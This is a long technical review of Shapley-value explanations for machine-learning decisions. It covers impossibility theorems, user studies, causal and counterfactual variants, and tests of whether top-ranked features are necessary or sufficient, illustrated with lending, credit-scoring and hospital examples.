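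They also depend on how close the score is to the threshold. In another case study, a model used Facebook Likes to choose who would see an advertisement aimed at people over 50. It chose a 34-year-old with a predicted probability of 42%, just above the threshold of 41.1%. Removing any one of at least five Likes, including Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have reversed the decision. For somebody far above the threshold, removing a single Like might not change the decision. Explaining the score has an advantage here because it shows the reader how close the decision was.

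(Five SHAP runs on this user's decision agreed on only one of the three most important pages. The top three became stable with eight times as many samples, so this was an estimation error and not a fault in Shapley values.)

Explaining a model's score is less helpful when a decision combines several models. A charity's simulated mailing system multiplied the predicted probability of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size. Yet that feature appeared in all six explanations of why the system chose to write to the household.

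### Whether a credit predicts the effect of a change

Suppose a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Kumar and colleagues consider a person with x = 1, whose output is 2. The average output is 0, so x gets a credit of +2. This person might reasonably think that raising x further would increase the output, but 2 is already the maximum.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses about this response, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the credits.

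They measure any rule for choosing by its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly choosing the second, over all models for which that one is true. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1, so no way of reading the credits can guarantee a better result than guessing.

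For example, suppose a feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and equals 0 in the instance being explained. The models x² + x and x² − x both output 0 for the instance and 1/3 on average, so the feature gets a credit of −1/3 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The general proof keeps a model's behaviour near the instance fixed and changes its outputs elsewhere to give the feature any desired credit.

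The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom, and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Baseline and marginal SHAP meet both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight line from a baseline to the instance. Conditional SHAP fails linearity when features are dependent, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

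The proof also needs two assumptions about the data and the model. First, the feature must vary continuously around the instance, and some reference inputs must lie outside the δ range. (Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.) Second, the class of possible models must include models that follow either hypothesis near the instance and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second assumption.

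The best reply is that a guarantee over all possible models is a lot to ask, and the models people actually train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average performance. They take models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. If the reference inputs average 0 and their nth powers average between 1/2 and 1, the credit has the wrong sign for the local slope in between a quarter and half of the models. (The proposition as printed leaves out the condition that the inputs average 0. It fails without it: for n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.84, the signs differ in fewer than 2% of models.)

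They also tested neural networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test examples per network. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to detect features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the outputs.

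SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Some methods that use only the area around the instance, such as taking the slope of the output, did much better on some tabular data sets. No method did much better than guessing on images, so those results are weak evidence about SHAP in particular. The tabular results are stronger evidence, because the success of other methods shows that some of these tasks were solvable.

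Despite the theorems, there are still several ways to learn how a model responds to changes. In a linear model with independent features, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the feature's weight, unless the difference is zero. For small enough changes, the slope of the output reliably predicts the response. For larger changes, we can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and we want to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a change more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

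The theorems also don't show that Shapley values fail to describe how an output differs from the reference average. But people often use Shapley values for more than that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

### Contrastive questions and short answers

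People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, according to Tim Miller's review of research on explanation, which Kumar and colleagues cite. Shapley values likewise explain why the model gave this output instead of the average. But the average may not be an outcome that anyone expected or could receive, such as the 3/8 of an approval that is the average for our three-feature lender.

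When people explain an event, they also select a few of its causes. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if kept at certain temperatures and if it has either of two mutations. This is the same rule as our lender's, with temperature in place of income. Lipton would name the temperature to explain why this beetle's wings differ from a normal beetle's, even if we know which mutation it has, because neither mutation is necessary.

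Kumar and colleagues think this preference is fundamentally at odds with dividing credit among all three factors. The conflict seems milder, since the Shapley values also rank temperature first when all inputs are equally likely. But the reader still has to decide which of the three numbers to mention. The right choice also depends on which beetle is used for comparison. If the other beetle was kept at the same temperature but had neither mutation, temperature doesn't explain the difference.

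There is also no standard way to turn Shapley values into a claim about a model. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a quiz about medical risk predictions offers four possible meanings for a feature's percentage:

- the change in predicted risk if the feature moved to its baseline value
- the feature's importance relative to its baseline value, across different settings of the other features
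- the portion of the risk that belongs to the feature
- the average risk of patients with that feature value.

The second comes closest to a Shapley value, but the others are natural readings too.

Misreadings can affect decisions. Kumar and colleagues describe research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. At one company, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their expectations.

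### User studies

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model's predictions. They randomly assigned each person to see no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactual examples, or counterfactual intervals, which give ranges of feature values that would change the prediction.

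Only the people who saw intervals made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. However, the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that intervals are superior to the others. In a second task, participants had to guess the model's predictions for new houses, which is a more relevant test of whether they had learned how the model behaves. No group did significantly better than another.

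*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared SHAP bar charts with sets of three counterfactual examples, among other kinds of help. Its 288 participants each decided whether to accept eight loan requests. The model was right on only five of the eight so that the researchers could see whether people would rely on it too much.

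SHAP did not make participants more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Participants found the counterfactual examples harder to understand, but relied on the model more and found the task easier with them when the model was right. The abstract says that counterfactual examples improved overall accuracy, but the introduction says only that they potentially did. The study scored participants' loan decisions, so even a clear improvement in accuracy would not show that they understood the reasons for the model's decisions.

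Other evidence favours feature contributions. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful*, propose that an explanation should help people understand a model, notice when its predictions are uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Cau and Spano describe a later study in which the same pair compared feature contributions with feature importance, similar cases and counterfactual examples. Feature contributions met more of these aims when people knew something about the subject, in this case predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Together, the studies don't establish that either approach is generally better for users.

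### Choosing the comparison to suit the user

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson 2021) tries to answer contrastive questions while keeping Shapley's formula. The user chooses an alternative outcome, the features to hold fixed, and how the others may vary. These choices define a "relevant subspace", and the program computes Shapley values using only reference cases from it. For example, an applicant could ask why she got an average credit score instead of a good one, compared with people of similar age and income.

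An example from a German credit data set shows why the choice matters. The model approves applicants with a score of at least 0.74, and 189 applicants score between 0.70 and 0.74. Since the average score is 0.70, ordinary Shapley values explain why these applicants did slightly better than average, although they want to know why they were refused.

One applicant, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a score of 0.73. Compared with successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics, the length of her loan gets a credit of −0.115 and the amount gets +0.061. Watson concludes that a shorter loan could help her get approval. The suggestion is useful, but a negative credit doesn't guarantee that shortening the loan would raise her score, let alone by enough for approval. Her lender could check by running the model on a shorter loan. The credit with the largest magnitude is −0.168, for her age,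 which she can't change.

Watson adds a rationality axiom to Shapley's axioms. It requires the comparison to give the user the highest expected benefit from acting on the explanation. Two patients with identical medical data but different food preferences may therefore get different explanations. In Watson's example, body mass index gets the most credit for one patient and blood pressure for the other. Watson proves that only rational Shapley values satisfy all the axioms, but the proof assumes that a comparison that leads to better choices must also fit the user's criteria better. That assumption is not obvious, because the definition of a relevant subspace doesn't mention benefits.

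Letting users choose the comparison may encourage them to search for one that supports what they already believe. Watson replies that sometimes no cases meet the user's criteria, that a small group of cases gives unstable results, and that users should state their choices so that others can challenge them. Disclosing these choices makes abuse easier to detect, but it doesn't stop someone from trying many comparisons and reporting only one.

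### Attribution as a summary for auditing and debugging

The case for Shapley values is stronger when an auditor has to summarise many comparisons. Watson gives an example based on COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The program's code is secret, so Watson trained a model to imitate its scores for violent crime. Watson then compared the 264 defendants with the highest predicted scores with 356 defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one earlier offence but scored in the lower half.

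It is hard to draw a conclusion from reading 356 counterfactual examples one at a time, but Shapley values condense them into one number per feature. The difference between Black and white defendants in the Shapley value for race was significantly larger when measured against these examples than against the whole data set. This is evidence about Watson's imitation of COMPAS and a reason to investigate COMPAS itself.

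Shapley values can also help with debugging. If a watermark on an X-ray has a large Shapley value, a developer has a reason to remove the watermark and run the model again. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might be useful in investigations like this, although they doubt that people can use the values to answer any specific question directly.

A small credit is less informative because contributions can cancel out. Kumar and colleagues also describe models that other researchers built to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs Kernel SHAP uses. So an auditor who finds little credit for race should still change the entry for race in real cases and check whether the decisions change.

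## Causal relations among the features

When an auditor changes one entry in an applicant's record, the other entries stay the same, but in life a change in one feature often changes others. For example, somebody who loses a steady job may have to sell the house they would have used as collateral. Most of our examples so far have assumed independent features, so we could ignore such links. When features depend on each other, their Shapley values depend on how we treat these links.

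### A lender who looks only at collateral

Suppose a lender approves anyone with collateral and ignores everything else on the form, including steady income. In the lender's records, half the applicants have both a steady income and collateral, and the other half have neither. We want to explain the approval of an applicant who has both.

Everyone with an income in these records also has collateral. With the conditional value function, learning that an applicant has an income therefore raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, just as learning that she has collateral does. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/4, although the lender never looks at income.

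The marginal value function gives 1/2 to collateral and nothing to income. But to get this result, we have to run the classifier on people with only one of the two, who never appear in the records. This is harmless here because the rule is simple and we know it. It is riskier with a neural network, because the training data did not determine what the network should output for impossible inputs. For example, in the census data that Frye and colleagues use, the marginal value function can combine "never married" with "husband".

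### Intervening on the inputs or on the world

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same kind of example to defend the marginal version. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the model. The true features may affect one another in ways we don't understand, but the only causal relation that matters here for the entered values is that they cause the output.

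If we set some of the inputs by hand, we cut their connection to the person's true features, and the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. Judea Pearl's notation writes do(X = x) for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing its value. In this notation, with R again the features outside S,

E[ output | do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditional averages instead describe what we should expect after *observing* the features in S. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional averages but right to approximate them with marginal ones, so researchers who tried to estimate the conditional averages better were making SHAP worse.

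Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want explanations that account for causes in the world. They object that marginal values can show only direct effects, so a genetic marker that affects a prediction through other features would get no credit. Their other example is a model that is given the season and the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. If the model ignores the season, marginal values explain its predictions for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter in the same way. But the season partly causes the temperature, and 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

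Janzing and colleagues seem right about what a model does with its inputs, but their argument doesn't show that everyone should ask about that. The conditional version doesn't answer the question about the world either, because it gives the lender's applicant the same values whether her income paid for her collateral or her parents provided both. Research on the choice between the two versions continued in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024).

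### Asymmetric Shapley values

To compare the causal versions, we need features that are less strongly correlated. Suppose half the applicants have a steady income. Of these, three quarters have collateral, compared with one quarter of the applicants without a steady income. Income helps people buy property, so it is a cause of collateral. The lender still looks only at collateral, and our applicant still has both a steady income and collateral.

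Half of all applicants get a loan. Learning that an applicant has an income raises her chance of approval to 3/4, and learning that she has collateral makes approval certain. Ordinary conditional Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be learned. Income adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 1/8. Collateral gets the remaining 3/8 of the total increase of 1/2.

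Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom because it requires two features with identical information to share the credit equally, even if we know that one of them determines the other. Their asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, weighted equally. In our example, the only such order puts income first. Income gets 1/4 for what it adds alone, and collateral gets the remaining 1/4.

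Asymmetric Shapley values can be computed from an incomplete causal order. For a neural network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, Frye and colleagues assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before eight other features, such as education and marital status. One in 495 of the possible orderings of these twelve features fits that assumption. They then averaged the values over the whole data set to measure each feature's contribution to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the accuracy. That share is substantial because the model was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class.

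Frye and colleagues also put effects before causes in the ordering to look for unfair discrimination. A college may consider it fair that men and women apply to different departments, some of which are harder to get into. If the choice of department always comes before gender in the ordering, the credit for gender measures what gender adds once we know the department. If gender still gets credit, that is a sign that it influences the decision through some other route.

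### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all four axioms and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This looks like the formula that Janzing and colleagues use, but the intervention now changes the person's actual circumstances rather than the entries on the form. Giving someone an income may lead her to acquire collateral, but giving her collateral doesn't change her income, because the effect runs only from income to collateral.

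The direct part of each contribution is the change in the average output when we fix the feature and hold the distribution of the unknown features unchanged. The indirect part is the further change when fixing the feature also changes that distribution. For the lender who looks only at collateral, income has no direct part. Its indirect part is 1/4 if income comes first and zero if it comes second, for an average of 1/8. Collateral gets 3/8, all of it direct.

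The same data could have arisen in other ways. Perhaps some applicants own property they rent out, so the collateral produces the income. Or perhaps wealthy parents help their children get both a job and a house. The table gives the value of income followed by the value of collateral under each causal story.

| Version | Income leads to collateral | Collateral leads to income | Parents provide both |
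|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 3/8 |
| Asymmetric | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8 |
| Causal | 1/8, 3/8 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |

The marginal and conditional values are the same in every column. In the last column, the asymmetric version still credits income, because it uses conditional averages and neither feature comes before the other. Causal Shapley values correctly give income no credit there, since giving an applicant an income would not give her a house.

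Asymmetric values are also sensitive to causal links that have no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. Each feature gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we add the assumption that the first feature causes the second, but with zero strength, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values stay at 1/4.

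It is less clear which version is better when there is a real causal chain. Heskes and colleagues trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted just over 6,100 rentals for the October day and just over 6,200 for the December day. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while asymmetric values gave most weight to the season. Causal values credited both temperature and season, which Heskes and colleagues find the most natural explanation. They accept that people often blame the first cause in a sequence of events, which would favour the asymmetric version, and they leave it to later user studies to determine which explanations people need.

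### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal Shapley values describe the average effect of an intervention in the population. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) instead ask what would have happened to a particular person, given everything observed about that person and the outcome.

The natural total effect of a set of variables is the actual outcome minus the outcome the same person would have had with another person's values for those variables, where the other person is drawn at random. Several combinations of hidden factors may fit what we observe about the person, so we average the difference over those combinations. The counterfactual Shapley value of a feature is the amount it adds to this effect, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added.

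In our chain from income to collateral, redrawing the applicant's income removes it half the time. If having an income never prevents anyone from acquiring collateral, two thirds of the people who have both would have no collateral without their income. She therefore loses the loan with probability 1/3 when we redraw her income. When we redraw her collateral, alone or along with her income, she loses the loan with probability 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/6 to income and 1/3 to collateral.

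Lee and colleagues propose three criteria for a good explanation:

- **Causal admissibility.** A feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome for anyone who fits the observations, whatever the values of the other features.
- **Explanatory power.** A feature gets a nonzero value whenever some admissible method could detect that it was a cause.
- **Normality.** A cause gets more credit if it is more unusual, as lightning is compared with oxygen when we explain a forest fire.

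The case of Alice, who gets flu despite having had a flu shot, illustrates admissibility. In the model, the shot never causes flu and usually prevents it, so it can't be why she fell ill. The conditional and causal versions nevertheless give the shot −0.81, because it lowers the average risk of flu from 82% to 1%. The counterfactual version gives it zero. Admissibility resembles the demand that irrelevant features get no credit, and it has the same drawback. Alice can't learn from a zero that the shot usually protects people, as she could from the negative value.

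Lee and colleagues prove that their values meet all three criteria, with rare exceptions for explanatory power, and find that none of the earlier methods they compare does. The exceptions arise because effects can still cancel. Suppose that raising X1 by one unit lowers the outcome by 1 directly but raises it by 2 through X2. The net effect is +1, but the counterfactual Shapley value of X1 is zero because it averages X1's contributions in the two feature orders, which are +1 (the net effect) and −1 (the direct effect). Lee and colleagues address this by reporting the variance of the contributions as well as their average.

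If the only feature is binary, and both it and the outcome are present, its counterfactual Shapley value is the probability that a random person lacks the feature, multiplied by Pearl's probability of necessity. This is the closest link between Shapley values and necessity in any of the causal versions. The formula also shows a drawback of the normality criterion, which is that a requirement nearly everyone meets gets a low score, as it does with RESP. For example, if a lender requires an income and 90% of applicants have one, income gets only 0.1.

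Lee and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. Hue was strongly correlated with the digit, except that all images of the digit zero were white, so hue could not affect them. They trained one classifier on the coloured images and another on greyscale copies, which can't use hue. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional Shapley values for hue were correctly zero for the greyscale classifier, but they were nonzero for the colour classifier, even on the white images. For those images, the counterfactual method produced ranges that included the correct value of zero but also other values, so they didn't establish that hue had no effect.

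### Necessity and sufficiency from a causal graph

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that uses causal links without computing Shapley values. LEWIS is based on Pearl's probabilities of causation. It estimates the probability of necessity for approved applicants and the probability of sufficiency for refused ones. The user can calculate either score for everyone, for a group such as older applicants, or for one person.

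The scores include effects that pass through other features. If nothing else influences both income and collateral, and having an income never costs anyone a loan, the necessity of income for our applicant's approval is

[ P(refused | no income) − P(refused | income) ] / P(approved | income) = (3/4 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 2/3

Two thirds of the approved applicants with an income would have been refused if they had never had one, because they would have had no collateral. If we delete only the income from their forms, nobody loses a loan. Both results are correct, but they concern different changes.

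The formula requires monotonicity, the assumption that raising a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. Without it, some people might have collateral only because they have no income, and the necessity of income could be anywhere between 2/3 and 1. The counterfactual Shapley value of income would then lie between 1/6 and 1/4. Galhotra and colleagues derive such bounds for cases where the assumption may fail. When they violated monotonicity in simulated credit data, the estimated scores stayed within 5% of the true ones as long as the violation was moderate.

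Galhotra and colleagues also compared LEWIS with SHAP on simulated data in which age and sex affected a credit score only through other features, such as savings and account status. SHAP gave age and sex values close to zero, while LEWIS recovered their indirect influence. They treat this as a failure of SHAP, but values close to zero are correct for someone auditing only how the model uses its inputs. Someone worried about discrimination also needs the indirect effects, because a lender can disadvantage a group without asking applicants whether they belong to it.

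### Advice for a refused applicant

Causal links matter most when an explanation is used as advice. Watson and colleagues examined the case of a 23-year-old man in the German credit data who was refused a 45-month loan for a radio or television. They searched for the smallest changes that could lead to approval, first treating the features as independent and then letting each change affect other features through an assumed causal model. The number in brackets measures how far the new values are from his present ones.

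| Features treated as independent | Effects followed through the causal model |
|---|---|
| highly skilled job (1) | age 24 (0.07) |
| no checking account listed (1) | being female (1) |
| 30-month loan (1.25) | highly skilled job (1) |
| age 34 and no savings listed (1.84) | renting a home (1) |
| age 65 and owning a home (4.23) | no savings listed (1) |

If the features are treated as independent, changing age alone is never enough to change the lender's decision. In the causal model, being one year older is enough, because age also affects other features that the lender considers. The search therefore favours features near the start of the causal graph.

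Watson and colleagues invented the equations for illustration. They also set the required probability of approval at zero, so a change on the list may not reliably get the applicant approved. The example shows that advice can depend on causal assumptions, but it isn't evidence that waiting a year would get him the loan. He also can't act on the suggestion to be female, although an auditor might want to investigate it.

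LEWIS can also search for advice, and the user can choose which features may change. Galhotra and colleagues tested it on 1,000 refused applicants in simulated data, requiring at least a 90% chance of approval. Every recommendation met this requirement with the least possible effort.

### Averages of causal effects

A Shapley value computed with a causal value function is still an average, but it averages causal effects in the world. This makes it more useful than a conditional average to anyone who wants to know about the world.

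Averaging still hides information about the lenient lender, who accepts either security, and the strict lender, who requires both. When the two securities don't affect each other and have no common cause, we learn nothing about one by setting the other. Causal Shapley values then equal the ordinary ones, and so do asymmetric values, since there is no causal order to respect. The natural total effect of a set of securities is the probability that redrawing them reverses the approval. This gives the dual game, which has the same Shapley values, so counterfactual values also equal the ordinary ones.

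If both lenders approve three quarters of their applicants, all these methods therefore give an applicant with both securities the same explanation at either lender, 1/8 for each security. Given all her features, LEWIS would give her collateral a necessity of 0 at the lenient lender and 1 at the strict lender. So to find out whether a decision depended on a feature, we have to measure necessity directly, whether or not the features affect one another.

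### How much causal knowledge each method needs

| Method | What the user has to know or assume about the features |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | no causal relations among them |
| Conditional Shapley values | no causal relations, but how the features vary together |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | which features come before which, even if only for a few |
| Causal Shapley values | a partial order, and whether other links come from common causes or mutual influence |
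| LEWIS | a causal graph, plus monotonicity for exact scores |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | a full causal model for exact values in general; experiments may give bounds |
| Watson and colleagues' causal search for advice | the full equations in their example, though partial knowledge could also serve |

The asymmetric, causal and counterfactual versions also require estimates of how the features vary together. More data can improve these estimates but can't replace causal knowledge. Lee and colleagues prove that, when all variables are binary, observational data alone give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. The same data fit some causal models in which the value is at its possible maximum and others in which it is at its possible minimum.

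Frye and colleagues consider it exceedingly rare to know the full causal model in machine learning, where data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features. Causal discovery algorithms can instead infer a graph from data. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies this approach to credit ratings and uses LEWIS's scores. But Frye and colleagues warn that the performance of discovery algorithms varies widely. A missing or reversed arrow between income and collateral would change the advice an applicant gets.

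## Testing single features for necessity and sufficiency

Anyone with access to a classifier can test how it uses its inputs without a causal graph. If SHAP ranks a feature first, they can change that feature, leave the others alone and see whether the decision changes. Mothilal and colleagues used this idea to build a test for any method that ranks features. They applied it to SHAP and to LIME, a popular alternative that alters an instance at random, runs the model on the results and fits a linear formula to the outputs, using the formula's weights as feature scores. They concluded that the features both methods rank highest are often neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision.

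### Changing one feature, or all the others

The test uses a counterfactual generator, a program that searches for changes to an instance that alter the classifier's decision. To measure the necessity of the k-th ranked feature, the researchers let the generator change only that feature and count the counterfactual examples it finds. To measure sufficiency, they freeze that feature, let the generator change all the others, and measure how much lower the count is than when all features can change. They count only distinct examples that receive a different decision from the original instance.

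Suppose the researchers request m examples for each of N instances. Write G(·) for the total number the generator finds when it may change only the features in the brackets. Then

Necessity = G(k) / (m·N)

Sufficiency = G(all) / (m·N) − G(all except k) / (m·N)

The subtraction is needed because a generator sometimes fails even when it is allowed to change every feature, and such failures shouldn't count as sufficiency. Mothilal and colleagues intended the two scores as practical versions of but-for α and of β.

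The researchers used two methods to generate examples. They ran the first, from Wachter and colleagues, repeatedly from random starting points to get several examples, so it could return the same example more than once. The second, DiCE, searches for several examples at once and favours sets whose members differ from one another.

The three data sets were Adult-Income (whether a person earns over $50,000), LendingClub (whether a borrower will repay) and German-Credit (whether an applicant is a good credit risk). The first two have 8 features each, and German-Credit has 20. The researchers tested 200 instances from each data set and requested between one and eight examples per instance.

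Mothilal and colleagues ran SHAP with a single baseline, the median of every feature, because a larger reference set made the program too slow. This choice can change the result a lot. For the model that outputs 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, SHAP gave x1 and x2 scores of 0.69 and 0.28 with the training data as the reference, but 1 and 0 with the median. The test therefore covers only one version of SHAP, as they acknowledge.

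### How many examples to request

We can use our three-feature lender to show what the scores measure. For the applicant with all three features, we assume that a generator always finds all five possible kinds of refused applicant.

| Examples requested | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of income | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Necessity of collateral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency of income | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
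| Sufficiency of collateral | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Income's necessity falls from 1 to 1/8, although the lender requires an income in every case. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct example, however many the researchers request. Income's sufficiency rises and then falls for reasons unrelated to the lender.

The scores are easiest to interpret when the researchers request a single example. With a perfect generator, a feature's necessity is then 1 if the feature is a but-for cause and 0 otherwise. Its sufficiency is 1 only if the feature guarantees the decision by itself, provided that some other input would get a different decision.

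When a model has many features, a feature's sufficiency score can be 0 even if its β is high. For example, in a model with 20 yes-or-no features, one feature might keep the decision the same for 99% of the possible settings of the other 19. Its β is 0.99 if all settings are equally likely. But the remaining 1% contains more than 5,000 counterfactual examples, and finding eight of them is enough to make the feature's measured sufficiency 0. So a score near zero shows that β isn't 1 or extremely close to 1, but it isn't evidence that β is low.

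### Results on income and credit data

In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many scores were below 30%. When the generators could instead change all the features outside the top three, they almost always succeeded. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly.

The dominant feature in the LendingClub data is the loan grade, which has seven levels and which the company assigns to indicate how likely a borrower is to repay. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of borrowers and SHAP for 73%. When the researchers requested one counterfactual example, changing only LIME's top feature reversed the decision for almost every borrower. When they requested more than four and used DiCE to generate them, the features outside the top three scored higher on necessity than the grade. Part of this must come from how necessity is calculated, because a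 seven-level grade has only six other values. Even if all six reversed the decision, the grade's necessity could not exceed 75% with eight examples requested.

This limit can't explain all the low scores, since it doesn't apply to requests for a single example. For at least half of the decisions in German-Credit, the generators found no way to reverse the decision by changing only the feature that LIME or SHAP had ranked first. A search can miss a change that exists, but if the feature has only a few values, it would be easy to check them all. If no such change exists, anyone who assumes the decision depends on the top feature will be wrong about at least half of these applicants.

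The comparison with the features outside the top three is much less informative, because in German-Credit it is between one feature and seventeen. If changing the seventeen can reverse a decision, this shows only that the top three together don't guarantee it. At our lender, the two securities together do as well on this test as income, although neither is necessary by itself.

Comparing single features at different ranks is a fairer test, and the attribution methods do better on it. Features that SHAP or LIME ranked higher were generally more necessary, with the one exception of LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education. The rankings are therefore informative about necessity, although a high rank doesn't establish that a feature is necessary.

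The test also doesn't compare rankings with the best possible ranking. If no single change can reverse a decision, every feature has a necessity of 0, and no explanation method could rank a necessary feature first. Reporting the highest necessity of any single feature for each instance would separate bad rankings from decisions that no single change can reverse.

Sufficiency scores were near zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit because the generators found just as many examples with a top-ranked feature frozen as without. In LendingClub, freezing the top-ranked feature made it harder for DiCE to find more than one example, but the score stayed below 20%. The Wachter method gave higher sufficiency scores on LendingClub, which Mothilal and colleagues attribute to the method's difficulty in finding several distinct examples with the feature frozen. The subtraction in the formula corrects for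 a generator that performs equally badly with and without the feature frozen, but not for one that gets worse when it has fewer features to change.

The low sufficiency scores are weak evidence against SHAP and LIME in particular. The long abductive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues found suggest that a single feature rarely guarantees a decision in a model with many features, so any method that ranks single features would probably fail this part of the test.

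### Ranking features by how often they change

Mothilal and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP scores with how often each generator changed each feature. They averaged each method's scores over the 200 instances and calculated correlations between the methods.

LIME and SHAP agreed closely on the two data sets with 8 features. The counts agreed with them on LendingClub, where every method gave the loan grade a high score. On Adult-Income, the agreement weakened as the number of requested examples grew. For instance, LIME ranked weekly working hours sixth on average, but the Wachter method changed them almost as often as the top three features. On German-Credit, the correlation between the DiCE counts and either LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative.

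These correlations are less precise than they look, because each is calculated from the methods' average scores for each feature. That leaves only eight pairs of numbers for the smaller data sets, and a single dominant feature like the loan grade can produce a high correlation even if the methods score the other features differently. Averages also hide differences in the scores for individuals. In Adult-Income, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race, occupation and type of employer higher.

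The most extreme disagreement in German-Credit was over the number of loans an applicant already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these features 13th and 18th on average, but DiCE's count put them in the top two for 98% of applicants. DiCE is designed to vary which features it changes, so a high count is not enough to show that a feature is necessary.

The two generators also gave different results. In German-Credit, the Wachter counts correlated less with the DiCE counts than with LIME and SHAP. Scores from different DiCE diversity settings had correlations above 0.96, so the choice of generator seems to matter more than that setting.

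Later work supports the point about generators. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides responsibility among features for the change from a refused credit application to an acceptable one. The same feature ranked first with two of its three generators, but a different one ranked first with the third, DiCE. Counts and attributions can also agree. In *CID* (2025), which uses data sets on diabetes and heart disease, DiCE, SHAP and LIME mostly picked the same top four features. *FLEX* (2025) extends DiCE's counts to groups of similar instances and accepts examples from any generator, so users still have to decide which generator to trust.

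### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues repeated the analysis on a neural network that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. The model uses 13 features from triage (the first assessment of how urgent a case is), 9 demographic features, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. They used only DiCE, because it can be hard to find several distinct examples with the Wachter method.

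LIME and SHAP agreed closely on the smaller data sets, but here their scores were almost uncorrelated. SHAP gave many of the complaints scores close to zero, while LIME's scores for them varied widely. The researchers cite earlier work on the instability of both methods, but the baseline may be a simpler explanation. If fewer than half of patients have a complaint, its median is 0. With the median as the baseline, SHAP must then give that complaint a score of zero for every patient who doesn't have it, however the model uses it. This may explain much of the disagreement if the researchers used the same baseline here as before.

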